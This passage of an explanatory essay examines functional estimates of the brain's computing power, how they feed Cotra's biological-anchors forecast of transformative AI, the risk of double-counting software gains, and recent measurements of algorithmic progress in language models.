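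The disagreement about whether resemblance declines or only levels off probably comes from the choice of networks. Gokce and Schrimpf mostly trained their networks on about a million labelled images, while some of the networks that did worst in the other studies were trained on enormous collections of images from the web. The disagreement makes little difference to an estimate of brain compute, since none of the three studies found that the best networks were becoming more brain-like in their internal activity.

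Networks that use less compute aren't more brain-like either. Gokce and Schrimpf trained networks including ResNet-152 and EfficientNet-B2, which uses an eleventh of the compute per image, and found that the different designs end up with similar scores for how well they match the brain. This is some support for using the same brain share for every year, because the newer network matches the brain about as well as the older one. But if engineers were getting closer to evolution's solution each time they saved compute, we would expect the newer network to match it better.

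Training can make a network more brain-like without changing the compute needed to run it. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues trained six networks, including EfficientNet-B0, to base their decisions on the parts of each picture that people had marked as important in an online game. The retrained networks predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons significantly better than any of the other networks did. The method adds nothing to the finished network, so this improvement required no extra compute at run time.

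Two results make the comparison with V1 look especially weak. Gokce and Schrimpf found that ResNets and EfficientNets score well on the neural tests before any training, when they can't recognise anything, and that training improves their V1 scores the least. In the study of monkey V1 that Carlsmith relies on, a network with only three layers, trained directly on the recordings, explained 49.8% of the explainable variation, nearly as much as the 51.6% for a network trained to recognise objects. Much of the match with V1 seems to come from the general design of these networks, which apply small filters across the image, so the match is poor evidence that recognising objects takes up any particular share of V1.

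Carlsmith argues for a share of at least 1% because, if the comparison makes sense at all, the share must be large enough to explain why the similarities show up in recordings and brain scans. If an untrained network shows some of the same similarities, we can't use those similarities to estimate how much of V1's work the trained network does.

An upper bound doesn't require the machine to resemble the brain, however. Kar and DiCarlo imagine a program that could predict exactly what a person would report about any picture. In their view, it would only begin to offer a satisfactory explanation of the brain's mechanisms if it also had internal parts that correspond to the brain's visual areas. But for an estimate of how much compute is enough, any program that made the right predictions would do, and the one that used the least compute would give the best bound.

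## Using a dated estimate in a forecast of AI timelines

A forecaster can use an estimate of the brain's computing power to guess how much compute it would take to run an AI system that does what people do. The forecaster then estimates how much compute it would take to train such a system, lowers that amount each year as methods improve, and looks for the year in which a developer could pay for it. The best-known forecast of this kind is the biological-anchors model, which Ajeya Cotra released as a draft report in 2020 while working at Open Philanthropy.

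Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a guide to the model by a research group that studies trends in AI, describes the parts of the calculation. Put together, they give a date when

$$\text{spending} \times \text{FLOP per dollar} \times \text{software gain since 2020} \ \ge\ \text{training compute needed with 2020 methods}$$

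Researchers often call the left-hand side "effective compute", as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. It grows if developers buy more computation or need less of it for the same result.

### From running compute to training compute

The brain figure belongs on the right-hand side. Cotra treats it as the FLOP a model uses per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that is the time it takes to process three or four words, because people read at about that speed. In Carlsmith's vision estimate, it would be the time needed for ten images. The training requirement is then

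$$\text{training compute} = \text{FLOP per subjective second} \times \text{examples} \times \text{subjective seconds per example}$$

The number of examples depends on how many adjustable numbers the network has. The last term, the horizon length, is roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. It might be one second for a task like predicting the next word, or years for a task like running a company. Cotra considered horizon lengths from one second to one billion seconds and called this term the model's largest source of uncertainty.

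She also included three anchors that work differently and gave the remaining 10% of the weight to the possibility that all the anchors are much too low.

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight | Role of the human brain figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime | 1e28 | 5% | Multiplied by 32 years |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e32 | 15% | Sets running compute and network size |
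| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% | Sets running compute and network size |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e37 | 20% | Sets running compute and network size |
| Genome | 1e33 | 10% | Sets running compute only |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% | None |

The simplest anchor is the lifetime anchor, which counts the computation a brain does in 32 years, or about 1e24 FLOP at Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s. Cotra adjusted this anchor upwards, partly because engineered things are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The evolution anchor doesn't depend on the estimate for the human brain, because it adds up the computation of all animals since the first neurons and treats the average animal as a nematode worm.

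The neural-network anchors magnify any error in the estimate of the brain's computing power. If the number of training examples has to rise in proportion to the size of the network, an estimate ten times too high makes the training requirement a hundred times too high. The genome anchor avoids this magnification because it sets the number of parameters equal to the number of bytes in the human genome.

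### The assumed rate of software progress

Cotra's main source for the software gain was Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed for ImageNet training halved every 16 months. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the model, reprints her explanation. She also mentions a study in which, on fixed hardware, the time needed to solve a standard set of optimisation problems halved about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017. Paul Christiano judged an older survey of six fields consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

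Cotra then assumed that progress towards a transformative model would be slower than on ImageNet, with the computation needed halving every two to three years. ImageNet is a narrow problem with a clear score that many researchers could work directly to improve. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so any savings would have to come from work on other tasks. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Cotra wrote that she had done very little research on this part of her forecast and that readers might want to change it.

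The rate she chose amounts to a gain of about 1.3-fold per year. In 2025, John Crox compared the forecast's assumptions with Epoch AI's data for the years since 2020, which put the gain at 3.0-fold.

| Source of the rate | Gain per year | Halving time | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3-fold | 32 months | 14-fold |
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7-fold | 16 months | 180-fold |
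| Epoch AI's data | 3.0-fold | 8 months | 59,000-fold |

Most of Cotra's error, counted in doublings, came from the vision rate she started with. Her decision to slow that rate down explains less than a third of it.

Updating the growth rate can move the forecast date by about ten years. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 1e23 FLOP to train. If the requirement is 1e35 FLOP, effective compute has to grow a trillionfold. That takes 22 years at 3.6-fold per year, the growth that Cotra's assumptions implied, and 12 years at the 10.7-fold per year in Epoch AI's data. Correcting only the software rate gives about 13 years. By comparison, overestimating the brain's computing power tenfold, which makes the training requirement a hundred times too high, delays the forecast date by two to four years.

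Updates to the model have moved its forecasts earlier. Cotra's median was about 2050, and by 2022 she had moved her personal estimate to 2040. In 2023, Tom Davidson published a version in which AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's version and got 2030.

Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research had guessed earlier that software would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also criticised the model for treating halving times as single fixed values. Using a range would have shown how much the forecast date depends on them. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

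Cotra also capped the total software gain, at a level that varies by anchor. Software progress would reach a 50-fold cap, the low end of *GATE*'s range, in 15 years at Cotra's rate but in less than four at 3.0-fold per year.

### Counting the same gains twice

Cotra's model estimates the computing requirement under 2020 methods, so a functional estimate used as its anchor must also reflect 2020 methods. Carlsmith's estimate does, because EfficientNet-B2, from 2019, was still the network that needed the least computation to match the human score in 2020.

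Suppose a forecaster in 2026 updates the anchor with a current network but changes nothing else in the model. At the low end of Carlsmith's middle case, the anchor falls from 1e15 FLOP/s (2019, EfficientNet-B2) to about 2.5e14 FLOP/s (2026, extrapolated). The model then divides the training requirement by the software gain since 2020, which is 8-fold if the requirement halves every two years, even though the new anchor already includes part of that gain.

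To see how much, we have to split the 8-fold gain into less arithmetic per training example, which also lowers the running compute, and fewer training examples, which doesn't. Here the first part is 4-fold, so the second is 2-fold. The training length of 1e18 subjective seconds in 2020 is made up.

| Calculation | Anchor (FLOP/s) | Training length (subjective seconds) | Further gain applied | Requirement in 2026 (FLOP) |
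|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 anchor, gains since 2020 | 1e15 | 1e18 | 8-fold | 1.25e32 |
| 2026 anchor, 2026 training length | 2.5e14 | 5e17 | none | 1.25e32 |
| 2026 anchor, gains since 2020 | 2.5e14 | 1e18 | 8-fold | 3.1e31 |

The last row is 4 times too low. The error is larger if the model calculates training length from network size, as Cotra's neural-network anchors do. The smaller anchor then also shortens training 4-fold, so the result, 7.8e30 FLOP, is 16 times too low. At the growth rates above, a 16-fold error makes the forecast one to two years too early.

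Faster progress makes the mistake bigger. At 3.0-fold per year, six years of progress come to about 730-fold. If that gain came equally from less arithmetic per example and from fewer examples, the forecaster would count a factor of 27 twice, even with a fixed training length.

The remedy is to start the anchor and the gains from the same year. A forecaster can keep the 2020 anchor and apply every gain since then, or use a 2026 anchor with a 2026 training length and apply only later gains. The first is easier with Cotra's model, because her other inputs also refer to 2020. A 2026 anchor also needs a lower cap on gains. If the cap was 1,000-fold from 2020 and algorithms improved 8-fold by 2026, only a 125-fold gain remains.

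The relevant year is the year of the network that determines the estimate. If someone uses a 2026 classifier but recalculates the correction factor from BiT-L, that year is still 2019, so it is correct to apply the algorithmic gains since 2019.

A synapse-based estimate can't cause this double count, because it doesn't fall when software improves. But it leaves the forecaster to decide which year's software could match the brain with that much compute, and counting synapses doesn't help with that.

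### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, thinks this problem undermines the whole method. The compute needed for a task depends on the program, so we can learn little from the amount the brain uses about what a very different program will need. He also argued that AI advances through unpredictable changes of approach, such as the move away from hand-written logical rules, which a steady halving time can't represent. He expected such a change to bring AI earlier than Cotra's model predicted. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes the dispute.

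The model does allow for better programs, through the software gain. Cotra also considered the chance of a breakthrough that would make an impossible training problem feasible. But she had to estimate both, and her number for the steady software gain, the easier of the two, was far too low.

Another reply is to claim less for the method and treat its forecast date as a soft upper bound. Epoch AI points out that training one enormous model with known methods is an unusually brute-force route to transformative AI, so AI could arrive before that training becomes affordable if someone finds a better route. Cotra herself thought the model gave too little probability to AI having arrived by the later dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then. The date works as an upper bound only if the brain estimate is high enough, which a functional estimate doesn't guarantee.

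According to Astral Codex Ten, no change of approach of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind had happened by 2026, and most of the improvement since 2020 came from greater compute and measurable gains in efficiency, as Cotra expected. But it also says Yudkowsky was right that her forecast was too late. He argued that AI would come sooner, either because existing methods paid off quickly or because people found new ones, and the first seems to be happening.

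This record supports the left-hand side of Cotra's condition much better than the right. Crox's date of 2030 matches what many people in the field now expect, but their opinion doesn't show that the anchors were in the right place. Astral Codex Ten leaves open whether the weighted average of the anchors was good method or luck. Yudkowsky's point about programs also applies in a mild form to functional estimates, which fell before 2019 without any change of approach as large as those he had in mind.

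### Rates for language models

Cotra expected the vision rate to be too fast for general AI. Most estimates for language models are even faster. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given performance fell about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates, which correspond to halving times of 8 months (Epoch AI), 6 months (Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei) and 7.5 months (a study of prices).

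*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent figure. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700, or by half about every nine months.

Some estimates are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each level of capability, fits a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level falls 16-fold to 60-fold per year. Unlike most estimates, this one includes post-training, the further training that developers do after a model has learned to predict text.

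All these figures depend on how we decide that two models perform equally well. Any single test has the same weakness as ImageNet, because after a few years every new model gets nearly full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale to get round this. They assume that

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

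where *C* is the capability of model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of test *b*, α is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a test scores 50% on it. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through others that took both.

On this scale, the best models gained 0.55 units per year, about the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues also used the scale to estimate rates of software progress, which were higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. The method assumes that one number can describe a model, which isn't quite true. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming test and worse on one that uses images.

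### Why small networks can mislead

Astral Codex Ten attributes Cotra's low rate to matching AlexNet being an easy task, with little left to improve. That may be part of the reason, but Hernandez and Brown found almost the same halving time for the harder ResNet-50 target. The amount of compute probably matters more. Training AlexNet took 2.7e17 FLOP, several hundred thousand times less than training GPT-3.

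*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests this directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with up to 29 million parameters and removed improvements such as newer activation functions and optimisers one at a time. Most of these improvements individually saved less than half of the compute. Together they reduced compute 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold obtained by multiplying the separate savings. Including improvements they didn't test, the researchers estimate that algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 reduced compute less than 100-fold at small scale, compared with the 22,000-fold found in the 2024 analysis.

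Most of the missing gain seems to come from replacing the LSTM, an older network that processes text one word at a time, with the transformer. The transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. At the amounts of compute developers used in 2017, the gap was about 77-fold.

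Suppose that a network's error, above some minimum that no network can avoid, falls as a power of training compute, with exponent *p* for the old method and *q* for the new one. If the new method uses compute *C*, the old one needs

$$\text{saving} = \frac{\text{compute with the old method}}{C} = k\,C^{\,q/p - 1}$$

times as much for the same error, where *k* is a constant. If the two exponents are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. If *q* is even slightly larger, it keeps growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the made-up example of a method that saves 1.1-fold at 1e20 FLOP and 4-fold at 1e25. For that, *q* only has to be 11% larger than *p*.

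Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate their results to 2023 levels of compute and can account for a 3,360-fold gain. The transformer contributes a factor of 352, and a better balance between network size and amount of training text contributes a factor of 3.7. Their extrapolation covers a very wide range of compute, so the exact numbers are doubtful, but the growing gap between LSTMs and transformers also appears within the range they tested.

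Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with up to 1e19 FLOP, using the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed 12.0-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. The two effects were nearly independent, so together they reduced it about 44-fold, which is coincidentally the same as the figure for AlexNet.

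| What researchers measured | Period | Fall in training compute | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's ImageNet score | 2012–2019 | 44-fold | 16 months |
| Small language models (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2012–2023 | less than 100-fold | more than 20 months |
| Language models at 1e19 FLOP (Patel and Han) | 2019–2025 | 44-fold | 13 months |
| GPT-2's performance (Cunningham and colleagues) | 2019–2026 | 700-fold | 9 months |
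| Language models of all sizes (the 2024 analysis) | 2012–2023 | 22,000-fold | 9 months |

At small scale, then, language models have improved about as fast as image classifiers, or more slowly. GPT-2 is also small by current standards, but its figure shows faster improvement. Some of the difference may be because that figure measures training time, which also falls when a program makes better use of its chip.

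Small experiments can also mislead in the other direction. Patel and Han think that carefully chosen text helps small models more, because they have little capacity to waste on poor text. They add that much research on models has aimed to stop large training runs from breaking down, and that this work saves little compute in a small run.

The three terms on the left-hand side of Cotra's condition therefore aren't independent. If spending on compute stalls, part of the software gain stalls with it. Davidson suggests a way to separate the software gain from the growth in compute. In his example, a company trains a model with 1e25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3e25 FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 1e26 FLOP to match the new model, the gain appears to be 3.3-fold. The company could also train a model with 2026 methods on only 1e25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5e25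 FLOP to match that model, the gain without any growth in compute is 2.5-fold. A forecaster who assumes slow growth in compute should use the second figure.

### The acceleration of 2026

Cotra has since moved to METR, an organisation that tests AI models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, November 2026) analyses log-perplexity figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case from OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 per year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

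We can't turn this into a halving time for software, because log-perplexity falls both when a developer uses more compute and when methods improve, and the curve alone doesn't separate the two. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers an ordinary explanation. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years. In early 2026 it released a model that combined two years of delayed research, and it then increased the compute in quick steps.

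There are also doubts about the measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4o divides text into pieces differently from GPT-4, which may have affected the scores, and that the test used little text. He still thinks the acceleration is probably real. The same data show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, because most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this kind of measurement leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

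If gw's explanation is right, a forecaster would underestimate the rate of progress by using only data up to 2025 and overestimate it by using only data from 2026. Over the whole period, log-perplexity fell by an average of 0.04 to 0.05 per year, about twice the earlier rate.
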